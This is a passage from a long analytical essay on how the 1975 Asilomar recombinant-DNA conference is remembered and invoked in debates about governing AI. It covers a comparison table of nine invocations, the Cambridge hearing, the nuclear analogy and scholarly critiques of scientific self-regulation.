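But the argument supports only holding a meeting, and AI researchers already held one at Asilomar in 2017. Hadjiargyrou does not mention that conference, where researchers and company heads adopted a principle calling for strict controls on AI that improves itself. Nine years later, he still sees companies racing towards such AI. Another meeting would have to differ from the 2017 one to achieve more, and the features of the 1975 meeting that he leaves out are the most likely places to look for that difference.

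His remark that many of the principles survive is partly right. Cobb writes that the biosafety protocols are still in force in the United States, and the idea of matching precautions to risk has lasted. But Grace found that the burden on researchers has mostly gone.

If Hadjiargyrou had added that the NIH could withhold money from laboratories that broke the rules, he would have had to ask what AI companies need that someone could withhold. A government could require a licence, or give contracts only to companies that follow the rules. Either way, he would have had to address legislators as well as companies, and drop the word "voluntary". His request might have become that AI companies and scientists should meet to draft safety rules, and that Congress should decide what a company loses by breaking them.

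Companies at the meeting would also argue much harder over the wording if they expected the rules to bind them, as Lederberg did in 1975 when he feared that the plasmid group's scheme would become law. They might not reach the 90 per cent agreement of 2017. Somebody would also have to be ready to adopt the result, as the NIH was in 1975. With these additions, Hadjiargyrou's letter would resemble Amodei's proposal of June 2026 for an aviation-style regulator, except that companies and scientists would write the first draft.

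### Nine invocations compared

The next table checks nine hand-picked short invocations of Asilomar for the ten features. All nine come from people or outlets that treat 1975 as something AI researchers can learn from or copy, and most are in English, so the counts cannot show how common an omission is among everyone who has compared AI with recombinant DNA. The table excludes longer studies because a case study such as Grace's covers most of the ten features.

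A dot means the main text mentions the feature at least in part. A reference to biohazards or safety guidelines is enough for the laboratory hazards column, and a reference to the NIH's rules is enough for the funder column. Rogers attended as a reporter, but that alone does not count as discussing the press.

| Invocation | Pause | Scientists took the lead | Laboratory hazards | Excluded subjects | Press | Lawyers | Votes against | Funder | Rules relaxed | Commercial interest | Total |
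|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's slide, 2015 | | • | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| Suleyman's book, 2023 | | • | | | | | | | | | 1 |
| Quartz, 2023 | • | • | • | | • | | | | | | 4 |
| Rogers, 2023 | • | • | • | | | | | • | | | 4 |
| Nazir, 2024 | • | • | • | | • | | | • | | | 5 |
| UNN, 2025 | • | • | • | | • | | | | | • | 5 |
| *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025 | • | • | • | | | | | | | | 3 |
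| Crowcroft's slide, 2026 | | | • | | | | | | | | 1 |
| Newsday, 2026 | | • | • | | | | | | | | 2 |
| **Total** | 5 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 26 |

Most of these writers recall that scientists took the lead and were worried about safety, but they mostly leave out the pressures on the scientists. None of the nine mentions the lawyers, and only two mention the NIH's rules. Their accounts therefore make the biologists look more public-spirited, and less worried about lawsuits and grants, than they were.

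Quartz, Rogers and UNN all describe heated or lively sessions, but none mentions that eminent scientists voted against the result. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb points out that the consensus also depended on who was absent. The immunologist Niels Jerne, who apparently missed the meeting because of illness, held views about scientific independence that might have strengthened Watson and Lederberg's opposition. Cobb thinks Jerne's presence could have undermined the meeting's reputation for overcoming differences.

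More surprisingly, nobody in the table mentions that the rules were later relaxed. An AI company might accept strict limits more readily if it believed that regulators would loosen them as evidence came in, as the NIH did. Perhaps the people who want limits on AI do not like to add that the biologists' fears turned out to be exaggerated.

The totals are a poor measure of how well anyone understands what happened in 1975. Russell's slide has one dot, but his 2019 book gives a much fuller account. UNN has five dots but omits the fact that most undermines its headline.

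### Money and weapons

No one in the table mentions the patent on recombinant DNA. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* dates Stanford's application to November 1974, when the moratorium was still in force, and reports that Berg and his graduate student Morrow knew about the plans before the meeting. Some Stanford biochemists had reservations, so Cohen and the university had to justify patenting a technique while scientists were still debating whether it was safe. The moratorium also made it harder to determine who had invented what, because it suspended some experiments that might have settled the question.

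Berg kept quiet about the application, so the participants worked "in the dark", as *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) puts it.

This omission matters for AI because several writers contrast the biologists, most of whom worked for public institutions, with AI researchers at competing companies. The contrast is real, but the biologists looked more disinterested than they were, partly because Berg said nothing. AI companies holding a similar meeting could not rely on the same ignorance, because everybody already knows how much money is involved. They would need some other way to convince people that they were not writing rules to suit themselves.

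Money may also help explain why the rules stayed light. McElheny recalls that politicians came to accept biotechnology as an important new industry that other countries, such as Japan, might seize "if America dropped the ball". Abiri attacks very similar reasoning about China and AI. If McElheny is right, the history of recombinant DNA includes an early version of the Regulation Sacrifice as well as a reply to it.

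In his essay on the meeting's absentees, Cobb also calls the possible use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons one of the most significant but least studied aspects of Asilomar. He raises it when discussing the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against such weapons. Elsewhere Cobb suggests that the new treaty seemed to have dealt with the problem. Wright's less innocent explanation is that the organisers had to leave out military, industrial and medical uses because discussing them would have interfered with the NIH's plan. Both explanations may be true, since the treaty would have given the organisers a convenient reason to drop a subject that might prevent agreement.

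A modern meeting on AI could hardly leave out deliberate misuse, as the 1975 meeting did. Two of the four dangers in Amodei's June proposal are help with cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, and a strict copy of the 1975 agenda would leave both out. The participants would discuss accidents in the companies' own laboratories, which are worth discussing, but would miss much of what people fear. None of the nine writers in the table says whether an Asilomar for AI should exclude deliberate misuse.

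### Means and ends

The historian Charles Weiner criticised the agenda more broadly. In a passage that Stevens and Newman quote, he writes that the organisers excluded larger ethical issues and possible abuses of the research, and that the meeting concentrated on the safety of the new tools for splicing DNA, "on the means, not the ends". Scientists had discussed much wider questions from the end of the Second World War until the early 1970s, including whether anyone should alter human heredity.

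In a piece that Genetic Literacy Project excerpted, a participant in the 1975 meeting reports a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because the organisers deliberately limited the discussion to safety. Berg and Baltimore told Grace much the same. Weiner is therefore criticising the same decision that the organisers are proud of, and anyone who wants to reach agreement as quickly as they did may have to accept an equally narrow agenda.

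Hadjiargyrou seems to want both. He asks for safety guidelines, which are about means, but also writes that "just because we can do something does not mean we should", which is about ends. AI researchers might agree within a few days on how to isolate a model during testing, or which tests it must pass before release. They have no comparable expertise on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

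The division is not perfectly clean, because deciding how many precautions a test needs means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and to whom. The biologists faced this too, since people living near their laboratories would share the risk but not the credit for a discovery. The participant in the Genetic Literacy Project's excerpt thinks a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to settle the wider questions. In the participant's view, experts can clarify those questions, but policy should come from a more democratic process.

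### The Cambridge hearing

Such a process began sixteen months after Asilomar. In June 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised hearing on a laboratory that Harvard University wanted to build for recombinant DNA work. According to the National Library of Medicine, Mayor Alfred Vellucci convened the council and invited scientists to answer the public's questions. McElheny notes that the NIH issued its Guidelines on the same day, so the city began questioning whether the national rules were good enough just as scientists received them.

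A citizen-led review board followed, and the city council passed what the National Library of Medicine calls the nation's first law regulating recombinant DNA research. Congress passed no such law, but the council's action makes UNN's "without politicians" wrong even apart from the NIH.

The hearing appears in the table's nine invocations only as colourful detail. Rogers mentions street protests in Cambridge and San Francisco and quotes Vellucci asking, "Is this the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream?", but does not mention the board or the law. The citizens who studied the matter for months let the research go ahead under rules, which is roughly what the scientists at Asilomar had decided. Without that fact, a reader would remember an excitable mayor and might conclude that the public is best kept away from technical subjects.

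The research also flourished around Boston, which now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that historians have concentrated on the meeting's brief, dramatic effect on molecular biology nationally and overlooked the local rules that followed in the Boston area. In Scheffler's view, the disputes and regulations there made the commercial industry possible rather than holding it back.

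This would have been a better example for Abiri and Nazir than the meeting. Elected officials made binding rules, ordinary residents helped write them, and an industry grew up under them. It is only one region, though, and it has Harvard and MIT, so biotechnology companies might have gathered there under almost any rules. But it is evidence against Berg's fear that a public debate would cripple the research.

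*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (LeMoult, 2026) reports that the hearing is now the subject of a play and that people regard it as a model of public participation in scientific decisions. Campos connects the hearing to AI through the question of who has a say in a powerful technology. He told Rice University that people who hear about the recombinant DNA dispute "might have AI going through their heads".

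For AI, citizens could copy the board's method more easily than its powers. A group of residents could spend months questioning experts and then write recommendations, as the Cambridge board did. But the Cambridge council had authority over a building inside its boundaries. A company can train an AI model in one place and offer it everywhere, so a city that restricted training would still be affected by models trained elsewhere. A citizens' board on AI would need the backing of one or more national governments.

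### Whether a comparison has to be close

With so many features missing or mismatched, can the 1975 meeting be useful at all in thinking about AI? Scholars have had a similar argument about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of the comparison say that AI is software with countless uses, that private companies lead its development, and that inspectors cannot count copies of a program as they count warheads. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that they matter less than the critics suppose, because many scholars are not proposing to copy nuclear policy.

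Copying a nuclear policy directly for AI would require the two technologies to be closely alike, but scholars also use nuclear history in ways that don't. Theories of deterrence give them a vocabulary for describing rivalry between countries precisely, including how an AI race would differ from the Cold War. They also look for mistakes to avoid. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed to protect an American lead, and according to one of the studies, an AI agreement with the same fault would fail in the same way. Differences between the two technologies can be useful too, since scholars learn something by finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Under those early plans, countries would have given up control of the technology to an international body, and discussing equally bold plans for AI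 is easier with that precedent.

The 1975 meeting has served in all these ways. Bromberg and her co-authors borrowed its vocabulary when they proposed data access levels modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Cobb's history of the patent and Weiner's remark about means and ends are lessons in what to avoid. Russell's slide widened the range of policies people could imagine by giving one case in which researchers held back. That purpose required only one feature of the meeting, so leaving out the other nine did no harm.

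Hadjiargyrou, Quartz and UNN use the meeting differently. They want AI researchers to copy it, or at least to follow its model of self-regulation, so their accounts need to include the parts that made it work. Omitting the embargo weakens their case only a little, but omitting the NIH weakens it a great deal, because an AI company that followed their advice would have rules and no one to enforce them.

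Another reason Hatz's defence applies less well to such writers is that she included only studies that engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and left out those that merely discuss the comparison. Most of the nine invocations of Asilomar would probably fail a similar test, since they cover the history in a few sentences. A comparison can be useful without being close, but the person making it still has to know where the two cases differ. Grace knew this, so her study remains useful even though she found that recombinant DNA matched AI badly on two of her six criteria.

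Hatz also observes that scholars have changed which nuclear precedents they study as AI has advanced. Early studies focused on the 1940s, when a few physicists foresaw the bomb, while later ones turned to inspections and treaties. She worries that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it. Interest in Asilomar shifted in a similar way, from safety rules in 2023 to coordination between rivals in 2026. The 1974 moratorium is the most useful part of the story for understanding such coordination, but only five of the nine invocations mention it.

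## How the remembered version of 1975 shaped expectations about AI

Most people who cite the 1975 meeting know a short version of it, in which scientists noticed a danger, stopped work, met, wrote rules and carried on safely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 8.0* presents this version to students, crediting the scientists with earning the public's trust and avoiding legislation by accepting their own restrictions. Anyone who believes it has reason to expect that leading AI researchers will restrain themselves, that one meeting can settle the matter, that experts can define the risks alone, and that voluntary rules will make law unnecessary. Much of the criticism of these expectations comes from scholars writing about biology.

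### Hurlbut on acquiescence and trust

J. Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University published *Taking responsibility* in *Science* in January 2025, a few weeks before the anniversary. Hurlbut begins by claiming that the meeting's real legacy is an approach to self-regulation. Its admirers think that scientists who govern themselves will win the public's trust and secure the technology's benefits for society. In their account, scientists have to avoid both the risks of the technology and the dangers of public reaction and overregulation. Scientists who accept this account see the public's response as a danger, so they will want to calm people before they consider asking for their views.

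Hurlbut grants that the approach may work for a while, with the public acquiescing and scientists keeping their autonomy. But he argues that in the long run it has produced "reactive distrust".

The argument depends on the difference between acquiescence and trust. Suppose AI companies agree on a set of safety tests, and people accept the companies' word that the tests are enough. If some of those people then lose their jobs to a model that passed every test, they will discover that nobody had considered jobs when choosing the tests. They may then doubt the companies' next assurance, even if it is sound.

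### Asilomar as a model for gene editing

Hurlbut had presented much of the evidence ten years earlier, with Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy at Harvard, and the bioengineer Krishanu Saha. Their paper *CRISPR Democracy* appeared in Issues in Science and Technology in 2015, while the US National Academies were preparing an international summit on human gene editing with the 1975 meeting as a precedent. *CRISPR Democracy* called that precedent "Asilomar-in-memory", a myth that did justice to neither history nor democracy. It argued that scientists at the real meeting narrowed the questions to the risks they knew best, so everyone else had to defer to them. When people later raised wider questions, it said, scientists took this as a sign that the public did not understand the science.

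Jasanoff and colleagues' main example is genetically modified crops. The biologists of 1975 planned for organisms that might escape from a laboratory by accident. They did not consider organisms released on purpose, because they felt unable to assess those risks reliably. American officials later approved such releases with little further debate, and activists had to sue to get the environmental impact statements that the law already required. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, and some countries restricted imports of American crops. Jasanoff and colleagues see the dispute as citizens reopening the questions the scientists had left out.

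They also dispute that the meeting won the public's trust. Under threat of legislation, scientists added a few public representatives to the NIH's advisory committee. When the Human Genome Project began, Watson set aside money to study its ethical and social implications, explaining that people might have called him "a closet eugenicist" if he had delayed. Stem cell researchers later accepted new oversight committees at their own institutions. Biologists would hardly have needed these measures if they had won the public's trust in 1975.

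Jasanoff and colleagues preferred a procedure the National Research Council described in 1996, in which people keep revisiting their original questions as they gain experience. They also wanted societies to be free to refuse a technology altogether. Revisiting the questions would suit AI, since a list of risks from 2017 is already old.

Shobita Parthasarathy reached a similar verdict on gene editing in *Governance Lessons for CRISPR/Cas9 from the Missed Opportunities of Asilomar* (2015), which Blue and Hogan cite for the view that the Asilomar approach missed a chance to deal with social concerns democratically. By 2025 she also blamed the meeting for damaging public trust. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), from the Ford School of Public Policy, summarises an editorial in which she suggested that the meeting may have made scientists less able to consider the concerns of people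 around the world. At the February 2025 session on AI, according to the Ford School, she said that a focus on technical knowledge "has exacerbated publics' disaffection with science". She argued that people feel deeply affected by science policies but have little chance to shape them.

It is hard to say how much of this distrust began at Asilomar. Jasanoff and colleagues themselves say the quarrel over modified crops was especially intense outside the United States, where presumably few people knew how some biologists had behaved in California. The quarrel was also about Monsanto, patents and trade, which no four-day meeting could have settled. There is better support for the narrower claim that the scientists kept several questions off their agenda and other people raised them anyway.

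### Kennedy's objection and Stilgoe's use of it

The complaint dates from 1975, when Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort "commendable, but…inadequate". He said the matters they were weighing went far beyond their technical competence, and that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The charge of privacy is slightly unfair, since journalists attended, though under an embargo.

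Stilgoe (2023), a professor of science and technology studies at University College London, applied Kennedy's words to AI a few months after the pause letter. He mentioned the 1974 moratorium and asked readers, "sound familiar?" The crucial fact for him was that the researchers and innovators whom the rules would govern had set the agenda in 1975. He thought the 2017 AI conference had been more inclusive but had repeated some of the same mistakes. He called its principles "weak and speculative" and said such principles had done little to make AI more ethical.

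Stilgoe credited Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman with voicing their fears when they did not have to. "But alarm bells do not tell us what to do next", he added. He wanted to hear more from people who would use AI and people whose livelihoods it might disrupt, and he hoped the British government's coming summit would include them. He had a stake in the debate, as he was helping to lead a new £31 million British research programme on responsible AI.

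Stilgoe's point about the agenda differs from the more common complaint about the guest list. AI conference organisers could invite a trade unionist and still spend the day on superintelligence. A more varied guest list, like the one in 2017, addresses only part of his objection.

### Berg's defence and Doudna's

Paul Berg gave the best-known defence in *Nature* in 2008, crediting the meeting with winning the public's trust and with decades of safe research. He wrote that it had allowed "geneticists to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Jasanoff and colleagues quote this phrase and object to it, reading it as a claim that scientists are entitled to go as far as they can unless somebody shows a danger to health. Berg may have meant only that the research went well and hurt nobody.

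Berg and Singer (1995) had made a fuller case earlier, in *The recombinant DNA controversy*. They reported that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident. Berg and Singer thought the public debate had helped to produce a consensus for a measured approach, though many researchers had grown impatient with it. Officials had been willing to adopt strict rules and then relax them as knowledge grew. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them.

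Berg and Singer wanted other regulators to learn from this. Officials sometimes restrict an environmental hazard only after it has done dramatic harm, and sometimes keep strict rules after learning that a risk is small. Guidelines that change promptly with the evidence avoid both mistakes. This is the most useful part of the defence for debates about AI, because it does not require scientists to be unusually virtuous or the public to stay uninvolved.

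They also explained that the organisers had left ethics and law off the agenda because there was too little time and the applications were speculative and far off. These were good reasons for a four-day meeting in 1975, but they became weaker in the following years as some of the applications arrived.

The safety record is weaker evidence than Berg thought, since Grace found that there had been almost no harm to prevent. The claim about trust depends on which years one counts. Time's *DOOMSDAY*, written during the controversy, reports that the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had allayed public fear, but "had only managed to fan it". Even Berg called the exercise in policy "nightmarish and disastrous" in 1977, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). If the public did come to trust the biologists, it was after years of argument in places such as Cambridge, Massachusetts,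 and the short version leaves those years out.

Jennifer Doudna has more recently defended shared norms among bioscientists. In Noema's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026), she describes how scientists who met to discuss CRISPR arrived at "a global sense" that they had to work together to make sure people used it responsibly. She believes most researchers feel part of an international community. But she also says there is "no obvious way" to ensure responsible use when a technology moves faster than regulators, and she wants at least a framework that scientists would respect. Noema contrasts such caution with the "hyper-scaling accelerationists of AI", but Doudna's quoted remarks are about biology.

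Doudna's own example shows how much those norms depend on governments. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Most of his colleagues abroad thought such editing was wrong, but he did it anyway. The Chinese government then closed his laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him, which Doudna says made it clear that others should not follow him. AI researchers could likewise agree on what nobody should build, but they would still need someone with the power to act against a company that built it.

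David Baltimore was wary of formal rules even after that episode. Slides from a talk by Hurlbut (2019) quote a remark he made in April 2019, when he had just chaired two international summits on genome editing. He said that because the science was moving so fast, "To make rules is probably not a good idea." Yet in 1975 he had helped write rules for an equally fast-moving science. The two positions are easier to reconcile if he objected to rules that nobody could change quickly.

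### The expectation that leading researchers will restrain themselves

Stuart Russell expressed a modest form of this expectation about AI in his 2015 slides. He cited the biologists to show that researchers can hold back, without claiming that they will.

The first real test of these expectations came in 2023, and the industry adopted no general moratorium on either developing or deploying AI. At a Senate hearing that May, according to Commonweal, Altman agreed that the industry needed vigorous regulation but resisted calls for a moratorium on development. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, instead proposed a moratorium on deployment to give officials time to set up a new agency. His proposal was closer than the pause letter to the biologists' idea of containment, because companies could have continued their research while keeping the results off the market.

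By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said they wanted to slow down. This is the closest AI has come to the remembered version of 1975, though most of what they proposed depended on rivals or governments.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) assesses such statements using two terms from the philosophy of language. A commissive binds the speaker, as a promise does, and a directive tries to get somebody else to act, as a request does. The blog treats the 1975 statement as a commissive, containing a commitment that the NIH could ratify. It classes the 27 entreaties of 2025 as directives. Their signatories asked others to act but promised nothing themselves, so a regulator has no commitment to turn into a rule.

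The distinction does not quite fit 1975, since the vote was not unanimous and the statement included recommendations for many scientists who had not attended. The 1974 moratorium was a better example of scientists restricting their own work.

The distinction between directives and commissives applies well to AI, however. The pause letter and the employees' statement of July 2026 are mainly directives, or requests that others act. Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic is a commissive, and a legislature could turn it into a requirement for every company. By late 2026, the leading developers had made very few promises compared with the number of requests.

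### The expectation that one meeting can settle the matter

Chehadé (2024), an investor writing in *Fortune*, called for a "seminal A.I. conference". He cited DNA research, nuclear energy and the internet as fields in which scientists had inspired the right safeguards. Government and business leaders already met at several international events a year, he wrote, but "thoughtful and independent A.I. scientists must urgently get together". In his view, the choice of participants had to reassure the public that they were free of special interests, geopolitical pressure and the profit motive. He hoped they would at least strive for a global consensus.

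His conditions would be hard to meet. Most AI scientists work for private companies, as Quartz noted. A rule against commercial interests strict enough to reassure anyone would exclude many of the people who know the newest models best.

Neither the 2017 conference nor the 2025 summit settled the matter for AI, and in October 2026 Hadjiargyrou was still asking for a meeting.

Berg would probably not have been surprised, since he wrote in 2004, in a passage quoted by Sandwalk (2007), that he believed the Asilomar model "would not succeed" with issues such as stem cells, gene therapy and genetically modified crops. Chehadé wanted his scientists to "make A.I. good for all", which is a much broader task than addressing any of those issues, and broader still than making particular experiments safe.

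### The expectation that experts can define the risks alone

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to stating this expectation. Blue and Hogan quote a statement from its website that meetings of experts "can significantly improve common understanding and improve our collective future". The statement does not exclude anyone else from having a say, but in 2017 the public could comment only after the experts had voted. The institute had moved away from that approach by 2025.

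In practice, experts still write most of the lists of dangers. The four in Amodei's June 2026 proposal do not include lost jobs or biased decisions, which worried Stilgoe and others. Amodei may want to deal with those by other means, and a power to block products should probably be narrow. But the head of an AI company chose which dangers the proposal covers, and Stilgoe had objected to the same kind of choice at the 1975 and 2017 Asilomar meetings.

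Taylor and Dewsbury, whom Blue and Hogan also quote, write that "the public role that the Asilomar story celebrates is one of dependence". Making Science Public finds much the same pattern in 1975 and 2025, with the public mostly watching scientists perform their responsibility and rarely helping to decide what that responsibility should be.

Experts have to answer some of the questions, because a vote cannot determine whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus.

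### The expectation that voluntary rules will make law unnecessary

The news agency UNN expressed this expectation in its 2025 anniversary article. Some of the scientists of 1975 had felt the same way. According to the Harvard International Review, participants praised the avoidance of government oversight as good for research.

By then, the heads of the leading AI companies had largely stopped arguing in public that voluntary rules would be enough. Altman told senators in 2023, "We want to work with the government". The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, and in 2026 Amodei asked for a regulator that could refuse to approve a model. A company might still oppose a particular law once it saw the text, but few prominent people still argue for relying on voluntary rules.

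The history of recombinant DNA supports the claim less than its admirers suppose. McElheny writes that for a considerable time Congress seemed likely to set up a commission for biology like the ones that regulated atomic energy. Kennedy, who sponsored the legislation, put off action in September 1977, shortly before the NIH's committee began to relax its rules. The legislation eventually died in a House committee, partly because the committee's chair and the chair of the subcommittee shaping the bill disliked each other. Scientists' good conduct and the new industry's money may also have helped defeat it, but people planning for AI cannot rely on similar hostility between legislators to block a bill.

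The threat of legislation also affected scientists who were never subject to such a law. Thomas Maniatis left Harvard to work under tighter security at Cold Spring Harbor, and other researchers went abroad. They and their investors feared that rules would differ from place to place. A single national law might have worried them less, and some AI companies might say the same about themselves today.

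### Evidence that the story changed anything

Russell and UNN cited 1975 to support their expectations, and Chehadé cited DNA research. These citations show that people use the story to argue for such expectations, but not that the story created them or led anyone with power over AI to act differently.

The best evidence of Asilomar's influence is what people said about their own plans, and that evidence is strongest in biology. An article that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part says that Doudna modeled her 2015 Napa meeting on the 1975 one. But Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015), by one of the Napa participants, notes that the group's published statement mentions Asilomar only once, in passing.

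Critics of the story may have influenced meetings too. Finneran (2019), the editor of the journal that published Jasanoff and colleagues, recalls that the 2015 summit became controversial before it began, and says that its organisers listened to the criticism. He also calls the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA "legendary" and dates it to 1973, two years early. Organisers in other fields still borrow the name. Georgia Tech, for example, published a photograph from the 2026 "Asilomar for the Brain and Mind" conference. Borrowing the name is good evidence that organisers expect people to recognise it, but it reveals little about how they ran the meeting.

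There is less evidence that the story influenced AI. Grace studied 1975 to find out whether early work on AI safety was hopeless, so the story clearly affected what she chose to investigate. The organisers of the 2017 conference probably picked the site for its history but did not say so in their own accounts. The pause letter is even weaker evidence. Blue and Hogan treat it as part of an "Asilomar AI process" because it called for a moratorium, but the letter never mentioned the biologists, and people can think of stopping dangerous work without having heard of them. The slowdown proposals of 2026 are also weak evidence, because they mostly cited banks, aircraft and nuclear inspectors. Companies that want to write their own rules have an obvious interest in doing so and don't need to get the idea from a historical example.

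Planning documents from the 2017 conference, or interviews with the people who chose its format, could show whether the organisers deliberately copied anything from the 1975 meeting. Without that evidence, the clearest case of deliberate borrowing in AI so far is the 2009 panel, whose chairs acknowledged the biologists' example but kept the comparison narrow.
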